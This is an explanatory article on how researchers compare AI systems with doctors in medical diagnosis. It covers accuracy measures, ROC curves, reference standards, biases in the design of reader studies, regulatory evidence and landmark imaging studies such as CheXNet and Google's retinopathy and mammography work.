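# AI and Doctors Compared: The Evidence on Diagnosis and the Problem of Defining Medical Advice

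## How diagnostic accuracy is measured

Diagnosis means working out which condition explains a person's symptoms, examination findings and test results. Since the 2010s, researchers have compared how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems and doctors do this. They began mostly with medical images, such as X-rays and photographs of the retina, then moved on to written cases and, more recently, the care of real patients. The results vary widely, partly because the systems differ and researchers have measured different things.

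In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published results for a system that works through a case in steps, first choosing what to ask the patient and then which tests to order. On more than 300 highly unusual and confusing cases, it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). These results don't settle whether a person with chest pain should rely on such a system. That person's illness is probably not rare or puzzling, nobody has written it up as a case, and the person needs to know what to do as well as what is wrong. Doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, according to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026).

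### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A test for one disease can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can flag a person who has the disease (a true positive, TP) or miss that person (a false negative, FN). It can clear a person who does not have the disease (a true negative, TN) or flag that person by mistake (a false positive, FP). The usual measures all come from these four counts:

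- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the disease whom the test flags
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the disease whom the test clears
- positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive results that are right
- negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of negative results that are right

Sensitivity concerns only the sick and specificity only the healthy, so neither formula changes with the number of sick people in the group. The predictive values mix the two groups and therefore depend on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

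positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The effect is large. In a hypothetical example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to two groups of 10,000 people. In the first group 30% have the disease, and in the second 0.6% do, which is close to the rate of cancer in a breast screening programme.

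| Of 10,000 people tested | 30% prevalence | 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 3,000 | 60 |
| True positives | 2,700 | 54 |
| False positives | 700 | 994 |
| Positive results that are right | 79% | 5% |
| Negative results that are right | 95% | 99.9% |

Both columns describe the same test. In the second column, there are so many healthy people that the 10% of them who get a false positive far outnumber the sick. To bring the positive predictive value back to 79% at the lower prevalence, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.9%.

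A patient with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the probability that they have the disease, but many studies cannot provide it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) points out that when researchers select sick and healthy people separately, they set the ratio between the two groups, so the data do not reflect true prevalence. Many comparisons of AI with doctors use enriched test sets, in which the proportion of cases with disease is far higher than in ordinary practice.

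### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most AI systems that read images produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as positive. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical example, a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. It scores each photograph between 0 and 1. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down.

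The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers devised during the Second World War, shows this trade-off with one point for each threshold. The vertical axis is sensitivity and the horizontal axis is 1 − specificity, the share of healthy people who get a false alarm. A perfect test's curve reaches the top left corner, while guessing produces the diagonal line.

The area under the curve (AUC) reduces all this to one number, 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It is also a probability:

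AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it

An AUC describes how well a system ranks people, and a clinic needs a threshold. The best one depends on how common the disease is and how much harm each kind of error does:

expected cost per person = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

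Krause and colleagues chose a threshold that gave high sensitivity, which suits screening. At that threshold, the system caught 97.0% of images with at least mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91.7% of the rest. Researchers should also fix the threshold before they see the results. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing it afterwards can make a test look better than it is, especially in a small study. Three of the 13 studies in a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, had not fixed it in advance.

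A doctor who looks at the same photographs answers only "refer" or "do not refer". Those answers give one set of four counts, and so one sensitivity and one specificity, which make a single point on the graph. A more cautious doctor of equal skill will refer more people and appear at a different point. The AI has a curve because researchers can apply every threshold to the same scores.

A common way to compare a group of doctors with an AI system's ROC curve is to average the doctors' sensitivities, average their specificities, and plot the result as the "average doctor". This understates the doctors' skill because ROC curves bow outward, so the average of two points on a curve falls below it. Suppose one doctor has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity and another has the reverse. Their average is 82.5% on both measures, but an equally skilled doctor midway between them would reach about 86%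 on both, if the scores of the sick and the healthy follow bell curves. An AI system at 84% on both would beat the "average doctor" but still fall below the curve on which the two doctors sit.

This has affected well-known results. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI used such averages. They instead fitted a summary curve through the readers' points, as statisticians do when they pool studies of a diagnostic test. One study they re-analysed was the 2017 skin cancer study by Esteva and colleagues, where the "average dermatologist" had fallen inside the AI's curve. The AI's AUC was 0.94, while the summary curve for the 22 dermatologists had an AUC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98). Only four of the 22 did worse than the average point. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of their data off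 published graphs by eye, so the figures are approximate, but the direction of the error follows from the geometry.

Drawing a curve for doctors also has problems. Doctors tend to work near the one balance of errors that suits their practice, so few human points lie at the extremes, and a line through the outermost readers will underrate doctors there. *Human Versus Machine* (2021) therefore recommends comparing individual points and working out which reader or machine has the lowest expected cost at a stated prevalence.

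### Reference standards

All these counts depend on knowing who has the disease. In practice, researchers choose a reference standard, such as a biopsy, a better scan, a period of follow-up or an expert panel's decision, and treat it as the truth, although any of these can be wrong.

Krause and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference standard matters. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had found only 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy identified by the consensus, and a majority vote of the three had found 88%. The specialists often disagreed over dust spots and lens artefacts that resemble tiny lesions. The reference standard also changed how much the AI appeared to improve when the researchers gave it sharper images. Its AUC for mild or worse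 disease rose by only about 1% against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus.

Random errors in the reference limit how accurate a test can appear. If the reference mislabels 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, and the two groups are the same size, a perfect test will disagree with it on those patients and appear to have 95% sensitivity. In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated a good but imperfect test on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. Errors in 5% of the reference labels cut the test's measured AUC from 0.977 to 0.940. They also calculated that with such a reference even a perfect test would almost certainly fail a trial that required 99% sensitivity.

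Errors in the reference standard distort measured sensitivity more when the disease is uncommon. A worked example in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive. The test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the reference standard correctly labels 90% of the positive cases and 90% of the negative ones. The reference therefore labels 180 cases positive, half of them wrongly, and the test flags 90 of those 180. Its measured sensitivity is 50%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

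Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived formulas that correct for this. In the same example, they recover the true number of positive cases: (180 × 0.9 + 820 × 0.9 − 820) / 0.8 = 100, where 0.8 is the reference's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. But the correction depends on the reference's error rates, and estimating those requires a better standard than the one in use.

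Errors shared by the test and the reference can instead make a test look too good. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the root tip of a tooth. In 34 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image the AI received, or the source of the labels was unclear. If a lesion does not show on the X-ray, both the human and the AI will miss it, and the study will count their agreement as a correct negative. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with human readings of the same images, but 47.9% when compared with CT scans read by specialists who did not know its output.

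In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard strongly distorted the difference between two tests only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. So when a panel of specialists is the reference for comparing AI with doctors, it might favour human readers from the same school of training, or an AI system trained on that panel's labels.

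Sometimes part of the group never receives the reference test. Doctors rarely order a biopsy after a clear mammogram, so cancers the mammogram missed may go uncounted, which makes sensitivity look too high. Only seven of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* checked women with negative screens against a cancer registry.

### Kinds of AI system

Early medical AI programs applied rules that people had written. The best known is MYCIN, an "expert system" that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to choose antibiotics. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without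 knowing who had written them or that one author was a computer program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student 30%. The raters often disagreed with one another, so a score near 100% was hardly possible. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the main limitation and left open how the program would affect patient care.

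Specialised image classifiers, which became prominent in the 2010s, learn from labelled examples instead of written rules. Google's retinopathy system is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network grades a photograph whose grade is already known, and an algorithm then shifts its numbers slightly to reduce the error. Krause and colleagues repeated this over more than 1.6 million photographs from 238,610 people. The finished system grades retinopathy, checks for swelling at the centre of the retina and judges whether the photograph is usable. It has no output for anything else, so it would not report a tumour in the same picture. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC suit this kind of system well because it answers a fixed question with a score.

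A language model learns from a very large body of text and answers in text. Given a patient's history and findings, it can produce a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain them, and suggest tests or treatments. Developers don't need to train it separately for each disease. There is usually no single score to set a threshold on, and the same question can produce different answers. Researchers therefore tend to count how often the correct diagnosis comes first on the list, or appears anywhere on it, with human graders or another model deciding what counts as a match. Some systems add software around the model. Reuters reported that Microsoft's uses an "orchestrator", which runs a simulated panel of clinical experts and coordinates the questions and tests.

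A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. A user can submit a photograph of a rash with a description of when it started, and ask an open question about both. This is closer to what a doctor does than interpreting an image or a case summary alone. Combining them also makes errors harder to trace, because a correct answer may come entirely from the written history. Researchers have to test the model with and without the image to see whether the image contributed.

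### What a claim of superiority has to specify

"AI beats doctors" is too vague to be true or false until the claim specifies the task, the comparator, the measure and the setting.

The task is what the AI and the doctors had to do. Yu and colleagues tested drug choice before anyone had identified the organism. The Microsoft researchers tested diagnosis of unusual diseases. Neither study tested triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care and where.

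The comparator is the person, group or usual practice that the AI is compared with. Some writers on diagnostic tests, including McHugh and colleagues, use the word for the reference standard instead. MYCIN outscored the medical student by 35 percentage points, but the best faculty specialist by only 2.5. The general physicians in the Microsoft study were not specialists in the diseases concerned, and a hospital would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The AI and the comparator should also be tested on the same cases. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) covered 82 studies, of which only 14 tested AI and clinicians on the same sample of outside data.

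Which model or doctor performs best on the same data can also depend on the measure. *Human Versus Machine* illustrates this with two retinopathy models and 15 specialists. One of the models is the best choice for a first screening if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. But one of the specialists is the best choice for following up people who screened positive, where disease is more common and the example treats a false alarm as five times as bad as a miss.

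A study's setting includes where the cases came from, how common the disease was among them, and whether anyone's care depended on the answer. An AI system can also lose accuracy through dataset shift, which occurs when the patients or equipment it is used with differ from those in its training data. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting such details. It adds or modifies 18 items relative to the general 2015 checklist for diagnostic studies. Researchers who follow it describe their datasets, the AI system and how they evaluated it, and any bias between groups of patients.

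## How reader studies are designed and how the design affects the result

Most comparisons of AI with doctors on medical images come from reader studies. Researchers give clinicians a fixed set of cases to interpret, then compare their accuracy with an AI system's or measure how accurate they are with its help. The researchers decide which cases to include, which doctors to recruit, what information the doctors can see and what counts as the right answer. Any of these decisions can raise or lower the measured accuracy of the doctors or the AI, even if their skill stays the same.

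### The steps of a multi-reader, multi-case study

The usual design is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several doctors read the same set of cases. Radiologists have long used it to compare one kind of scan with another, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often recommends it for testing new devices, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*.

Researchers first collect the cases, usually from hospital archives. A typical study has 25 to 100 patients with the disease, a similar number without it, and four to ten radiologists, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. The researchers then use a reference standard to determine the correct answer for each case. If the standard is an expert panel, its members should not also be readers, because the study would then score those readers partly against their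 own opinions.

The readers should resemble the doctors who would do the work in practice, and they should not know which patients are ill or how many. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, an FDA presentation, recommends asking readers to make the decision they would make in practice on each case, such as whether to call a woman back for more tests, and also to score how suspicious the case looks. These scores produce an ROC curve for each reader. Doctors don't normally give such scores, so Gallas suggests written instructions and a scoring guide.

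Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that scoring findings out of 100 does not reproduce clinical work, because radiologists report a lung nodule as present or absent. Scores and yes-or-no answers can also lead to different conclusions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI help raised the readers' AUC modestly but did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy.

In a study of AI as an aid, each reader reads the cases both with and without it. Many researchers separate the two readings by a washout period, which gives readers time to forget the cases. A month or more is common, with the cases in random order, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 reader studies of cancer imaging. Most had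 washout periods of between one week and six months, but four had none and let readers revise their first answer after seeing the AI's output. In one study, readers saw the same X-rays again two to six hours later.

A short washout favours whichever reading comes second, often the one with AI, because readers may remember the cases. But when Zhao and colleagues excluded seven studies that had no washout or did not describe the order of the readings, the gain in sensitivity with AI stayed at about 13 percentage points. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the gain, although it could still have affected the results of the remaining studies.

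In the last step, the analysis, researchers draw conclusions about doctors and patients in general from a sample of each. The Obuchowski-Rockette approach, one of the two common methods, accounts for the variation in both samples. It averages the difference between each reader's AUC with AI and without it, then estimates how much that average would vary if someone repeated the study with other readers and cases.

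Some of the variation arises because AI helps some doctors more than others. This part shrinks as researchers add readers. Another part arises because everyone reads the same cases. If the set happens to contain several cancers that the AI marks unusually well, every reader's gain will be too large, and a tenth reader will not correct the error. Only more cases will. In simplified form:

variance of the average gain = (variance between readers ÷ number of readers) + variance from the shared cases

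Researchers can therefore make up for a shortage of patients by adding readers, or for a shortage of readers by adding patients, up to a point. Obuchowski (2000) calculated how many readers and patients a range of designs need and concluded that four readers are usually too few when readers vary widely.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

About seven in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) in *Screening Mammography*. A set of 200 ordinary mammograms would therefore contain one or two cancers, too few to measure a reader's sensitivity, so researchers enrich the set with more cancers. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, an average of 49% of the cases had cancer.

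Enrichment may change how doctors behave, although it does not change the formulas for sensitivity and specificity. A reader who finds cancer in every second case may become more suspicious. Screening programmes also limit how many women doctors should recall, and experiments have no such limit. In Australia, the limits were 10% at a first screen and 5% at later ones when Soh and colleagues did their study. Greater suspicion and the lack of a recall limit would both raise the doctors' sensitivity and lower their specificity. An image classifier with a fixed threshold gives an image the same score whatever came before it. Enrichment can therefore favour either the doctors or the AI, depending on which measure the study emphasises.

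The source of the extra cases can matter more than their number. One of the studies in the review by Zhao and colleagues used 48 normal CT scans and 52 scans with cancers of the oesophagus that all the radiologists at the hospital had missed at first. This selection strongly favours AI because it leaves out the cancers that the doctors caught and the AI might have missed. Such a study can show that AI finds some cancers that doctors overlook, but not that it finds more cancers overall.

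Researchers can also make the task easier by leaving out ambiguous cases. Another study in the review used only X-rays from patients with lung cancer and normal X-rays. Such a set excludes the old scars, infections and harmless lumps that a radiologist has to tell apart from cancer. Leaving them out raises specificity for both doctors and AI, and can change which performs better.

In a hypothetical example, 80% of the people without cancer have clear scans and 20% have something harmless that resembles cancer. The doctor clears 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, and the AI clears 97% and 45%. Across both groups, the doctor's specificity is 88% and the AI's is 87%. If the study leaves out the ambiguous cases, the AI has the higher specificity, 97% compared with 95%.

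Reader studies that withhold a patient's history and earlier scans usually favour the AI, because radiologists can use this information in practice, while many AI systems use only the current image. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that most studies found that earlier mammograms improve radiologists' specificity and leave sensitivity unchanged. Radiologists working without them will therefore tend to raise more false alarms than they would in the clinic. Microsoft's test on written cases had a similar problem because it restricted what physicians could consult.

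### The laboratory effect

Doctors may also read differently in a study because they know no patient depends on the answer. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The set had a higher proportion of abnormal cases than radiologists see in the clinic. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. If this holds generally, reader studies underrate doctors and so favour AI, which gives the same output in both settings.

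Soh and colleagues disputed the finding, pointing out that Gur's radiologists had sometimes had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the experiment. In their own study, ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms they had reported in the previous five years. Only five of them could consult the women's earlier images. This time, median performance was higher in the experiment than in the clinic, although the difference was significant for only a few individuals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the readers' old and new decisions was 0.72 to 0.73 for those with earlier images and 0.69 for those without. A separate group that read the same set twice under identical conditions scored 0.77.

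Part of the improvement may come from how Soh and colleagues built their sets. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity in these sets was about 50% by design. Some misses are bad luck, and a reader who tries again will catch a few of them.

Where radiologists take the test probably matters little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 at the radiologists' own workplaces, and found no significant difference in overall performance. But both groups knew they were taking a test, so the study can't show whether radiologists perform differently with real patients. The laboratory effect is still a reason to doubt small differences between AI and doctors, though its direction is uncertain.

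### Who the readers are and how many take part

Radiologists vary a great deal in how accurately they read mammograms. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) describes a study of 123 radiologists who had read 35,895 mammograms of women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer. Their sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. Each had read only about 290 mammograms on average, most of them without cancer, so part of the range is due to chance. Even so, the result of a study that recruits four radiologists may depend on which four it recruits.

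Ignoring the variation between readers makes any difference between AI and doctors look more certain than it is, although a small group of readers does not consistently favour either side. The evaluation of CheXNet, a system that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, overstated certainty in this way. Its developers tested it against four radiologists on a set with only about 60 cases of pneumonia, and reported that it was significantly better than the average radiologist. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed the results to allow for differences between readers, and estimated an AUC of 0.73 for the radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.83. CheXNet's AUC of 0.77 is well inside that range.

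Recruiting doctors who do not specialise in the task favours AI. One study in the review by Zhao and colleagues asked whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye. Experienced head and neck radiologists normally judge this, but the two readers were general radiologists. Their specificity was 48% alone and 96% with AI. Specialists would probably have had a higher specificity alone and gained less from AI.

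Even among radiologists who read the same kind of image, the choice of group can determine whether an AI system does better than they do. *Reading High Breast Density Mammograms* compared 12 radiologists from Hong Kong and Guangdong with 13 from Australia on the same 60 mammograms. Among radiologists under 40, the AUC was 0.76 for those from Hong Kong and Guangdong and 0.84 for those from Australia. An AI system with an AUC of 0.80 on those mammograms would have outperformed the younger radiologists from Hong Kong and Guangdong but not those from Australia.

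### Thresholds and truth

Researchers who set the AI's threshold after seeing the results give it an advantage, because the doctors cannot then adjust their answers. *An Integrated Nomogram Combining Deep Learning and Radiomics for Predicting Malignancy* compared a model that classifies lung nodules with three radiologists. At first, the model missed 18 of 130 cancers and wrongly flagged three of 28 benign nodules. The radiologists missed 20 and wrongly flagged seven on average. The researchers then adjusted the model so that its specificity matched the radiologists' average, and reported an 8.6% gain in sensitivity.

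Comparing two readers' sensitivity at the same specificity is reasonable, but here the match depended on 28 benign nodules, each of which could change specificity by 3.6 percentage points. The confidence interval for the gain in sensitivity, 8.2% to 9.0%, also looks far too narrow for a sample of 130 cancers. The model also had measurements of the patients' fat tissue that the radiologists did not see. Other studies often leave unclear how the researchers chose the threshold. Of the 23 studies that Zhao and colleagues pooled, only one stated this explicitly.

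Bias also arises when doctors of the kind being tested set the correct answers, because an AI system trained on doctors' labels can share their errors. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) measured this outside imaging, in the prediction of birth defects. A model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses had an AUC of 0.828 against those diagnoses but about 0.533 against the actual outcomes, barely better than guessing. A model trained on the actual outcomes reached 0.677 against them.

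Twelve of the 34 cancer studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed treated a group's consensus as the correct answer, and one relied on a single senior radiologist. Others used biopsies or surgical specimens, which do not depend on anyone's reading of the image.

### How common these problems have been

The best-known assessment of such comparisons is by Nagendran and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence vs. clinicians*. They searched for studies from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning, the method behind most modern image classifiers, with expert clinicians on medical images. They found 81 studies without random assignment:

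- Nine were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the comparison before they collected the cases. Six took place in a real clinical setting.
- The median number of experts in the comparator group was four.
- The risk of bias was high in 58 of the 81.
- In 61, the abstract stated that AI was at least comparable to clinicians, or better. Only 31 said that further prospective studies or trials were needed.

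They also found records of ten randomised trials, only two of which had published results. Outside researchers could rarely check the work, because the full data were unavailable for 95% of the studies and the full code for 93%.

These figures describe the field in mid-2019. The number of readers has since risen somewhat. The median was 5.5 in the review by Zhao and colleagues, which covered studies up to February 2024. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* reports an average of 12 clinicians per cancer model, although a few large studies raise that average and at least one model was compared with a single clinician.

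Most studies still use archived cases. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, 12 of the 13 studies were retrospective. *Artificial intelligence in risk prediction and diagnosis of vertebral fractures* counted nine prospective studies out of 79, almost the same proportion that Nagendran and colleagues found.

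Risk of bias also remains common. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about 17 of the 34 studies they reviewed, including serious concerns about four, mainly because of the order in which doctors read with and without AI. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, included only studies that tested AI where patients receive care, such as clinics and emergency departments. They still rated 14 of the 20 at high or very high risk of bias, and none of the 20 measured what happened to patients. The reviews used different rating tools and covered different kinds of study, so their figures can't be compared to show a trend, but together they give little sign that the typical study has become much more reliable.

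Breast screening is the clearest exception. The 31 studies in *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* include randomised trials and prospective studies in which AI and radiologists read the same women's mammograms.

### What regulators receive

Developers also use reader studies to get products approved. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the 20 AI products for radiology that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. All 20 had tests of the software alone, and 12 also had reader studies, with 10 to 44 readers. In all 12, the readers' main score improved significantly with AI. The table shows five of these studies. The scores are AUCs or similar measures, on which 1 is perfect.

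| Product's task | Cases or images (abnormal) | Readers | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms on brain scans | 200 (50) | 20 | 0.717 | 0.751 |
| Nodules on chest X-rays | 320 (67) | 18 | 0.709 | 0.769 |
| Lung scarring on chest X-rays | 85 (19) | 25 | 0.808 | 0.846 |
| Nodules on chest CT | 36 (28) | 10 | 0.638 | 0.674 |
| Rib fractures on CT | 64 (32) | 10 | 0.782 | 0.820 |

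These studies had more readers than most academic comparisons, but some used very few images, and all five test sets were enriched. They also tested whether doctors do better with the product than without it. A product can meet that standard without being more accurate than a doctor, so approval is not evidence that AI beats doctors. One product for finding lesions on breast ultrasound had 100% sensitivity but 2.2% specificity when tested alone, which means it flagged almost every patient. Yet the doctors and technicians who used it improved from 0.630 to 0.773.

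The other eight products had no reader study. Five of them look for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT, and the regulator approved these on condition that the companies do further studies. The sensitivity and specificity of one of the five depended heavily on the threshold. Counting results of "mid" or higher as positive gave 85.0% sensitivity and 45.7% specificity, while counting only "high" results gave 55.0% and 81.5%.

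None of the 20 products came with a full account of the patients' age, sex and nationality or ethnicity, or with separate results for any of these groups. Kikuchi and colleagues looked at package inserts, the documents that hospitals receive, so the regulator may have seen more. The gap also exists outside Japan. In a study they cite of 691 AI devices cleared by the FDA, 95.5% of the public summaries lacked demographic data.

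### Reporting rules

Two checklists set out what researchers should disclose. One of them, STARD-AI (2025), covers diagnostic accuracy studies of all kinds. Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues published the plan for it in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021). The STARD-AI steering group wanted to fix unclear accounts of how studies had compared AI with people, according to *Artificial intelligence as a diagnostic aid in cross-sectional radiological imaging*. Another problem was that some researchers use "validation" to mean tuning a model, while others use it to mean the final test.

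The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) is specific to images. Researchers following it should explain how they established the correct labels, divided the images between training and testing, and trained the model. They should also describe the patients, analyse the model's failures and say where others can find the full protocol.

Many studies leave these things out. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies*, which applied CLAIM to research on brain tumours, found that only about 3% of papers analysed the model's failures with a table of its right and wrong answers, and 25% linked to the full protocol. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, a review of 27 studies on swelling of the optic nerve, found that most lacked clinical and demographic information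 in their results.

A checklist helps readers find out more about a study, but it does not correct the design. Researchers could follow every item and still test AI only on cancers that doctors had missed, as long as they said so. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines' Adherence in Nephrology* points out that a sound study may get a high risk-of-bias rating if its report leaves out information the reviewers need. Some of the poor ratings in the reviews may therefore be due more to incomplete reporting than to flawed research.

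### Why researchers still use reader studies

The main argument for reader studies is that everyone reads the same cases. In ordinary practice, each doctor sees different patients, so it is hard to separate skill from luck. AuntMinnie's *Multiple-reading protocol bolsters interpretation for non-mammographers* reports that in one group of radiologists, breast specialists found 59 cancers per 1,000 diagnostic examinations and general radiologists found 36.6. The specialists may have been better, or they may have seen more women with cancer. A shared set of cases removes the second explanation. *AI in breast imaging*, a review of 47 studies in which radiologists read with and without AI, calls the design "a robust framework" for judging how AI affects realistic diagnostic work.

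Reader studies are also much smaller and faster than the alternatives. If seven in every 1,000 women have cancer, a study would have to screen about 14,000 women to include 100 cancers, while a reader study can use archived cases from 100 women with cancer and 100 healthy women. Soh and colleagues make a similar point about individual doctors, most of whom see so few cancers each year that an audit of their ordinary work can take years to reveal a problem. Reader studies are also safer, because a serious mistake by the AI doesn't harm a patient.

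Several of the biases matter less when the same doctors read with and without AI. An artificial setting, an enriched set or a missing history affects both readings, so part of the error cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. The errors don't cancel when a study compares unaided doctors with AI alone, because the setting and the missing history can change the doctors' answers without changing the AI's.

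## What reader studies of medical images have found

The best-known reader studies compared an AI system working alone with unaided doctors. Four of them, from 2016 to 2020, are the main source of the claim that AI reads medical images at least as well as doctors.

### The studies that made the claim famous

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google described a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a forerunner of the one that Krause and colleagues later improved. They tested it on two sets of retinal photographs, and its AUC was 0.991 on the larger set (8,788 usable images) and 0.990 on the smaller (1,745). With a threshold that favoured specificity, it caught 90.3% of the images in the larger set that warranted referral and cleared 98.1% of the rest. Eight ophthalmologists read the larger set and seven read the smaller, and their results lay close to the system's ROC curve.

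The main weakness was the reference standard, a majority vote of those same ophthalmologists, so the study could not show whether the system detected disease that they overlooked. Krause and colleagues found that a majority vote misses some cases.

Also in 2016, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon take over the job, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

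In 2017, Esteva and colleagues at Stanford trained a network to detect skin cancer using 129,450 images, and compared it with at least 21 dermatologists on each test. For each photograph, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. The correct answers came from biopsies, a much stronger reference standard than Gulshan's. On 130 photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, the network appeared to beat the "average dermatologist", the result that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer later disputed.

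The task was also easier than a dermatologist's ordinary work because each test offered only a narrow choice, such as melanoma or mole, and nobody had to recognise the many other conditions that can look like skin cancer. But the dermatologists could not touch the lesion or ask the patient whether it had changed.

CheXNet, another Stanford system from 2017, rested on the weakest evidence of the four. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested it on 420 chest X-rays against four radiologists. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

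F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, both low on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers had no independent record of who had pneumonia, so they scored readers by their agreement with one another. A radiologist who was right when the others were wrong therefore lost points. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from fever, cough and blood tests, but these radiologists had only the images. The difference between the two scores disappeared when Oakden-Rayner and Palmer allowed for variation between readers.

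McKinney and colleagues at Google avoided several of these problems in 2020. They used mammograms from 25,856 women in the United Kingdom and 3,097 in the United States. They compared their system with the decisions radiologists had originally made in the clinic, so the laboratory effect could not have lowered the radiologists' scores. The reference standard was a biopsy result within 39 months of the British mammograms or 27 months of the American ones.

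In the American data, the system's sensitivity was 9.4 percentage points higher than the radiologists' and its specificity was 5.7 points higher. In the British data, its gains over the first reader were smaller, at 2.7 and 1.2 points. British screening uses two readers, and the system was only non-inferior to their joint decision, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

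The team also ran a conventional reader study with 500 of the American cases. The system outperformed all six radiologists, with an AUC of 0.740 against their average of 0.625. Both figures are low for mammography, probably because the long follow-up included some cancers that were not yet visible. The main criticism came later in 2020, when Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected that the Google team had not released its code or described its methods fully enough for outsiders to rebuild the system and check the result.

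### What the pooled results add

Pooling many studies reduces the influence of any one of them but doesn't correct flaws in their designs. The best-known attempt is *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, by Liu and colleagues. They reviewed 31,587 search results up to June 2019 and kept 82 studies. In the 69 with enough data to calculate accuracy, AI's sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100%.

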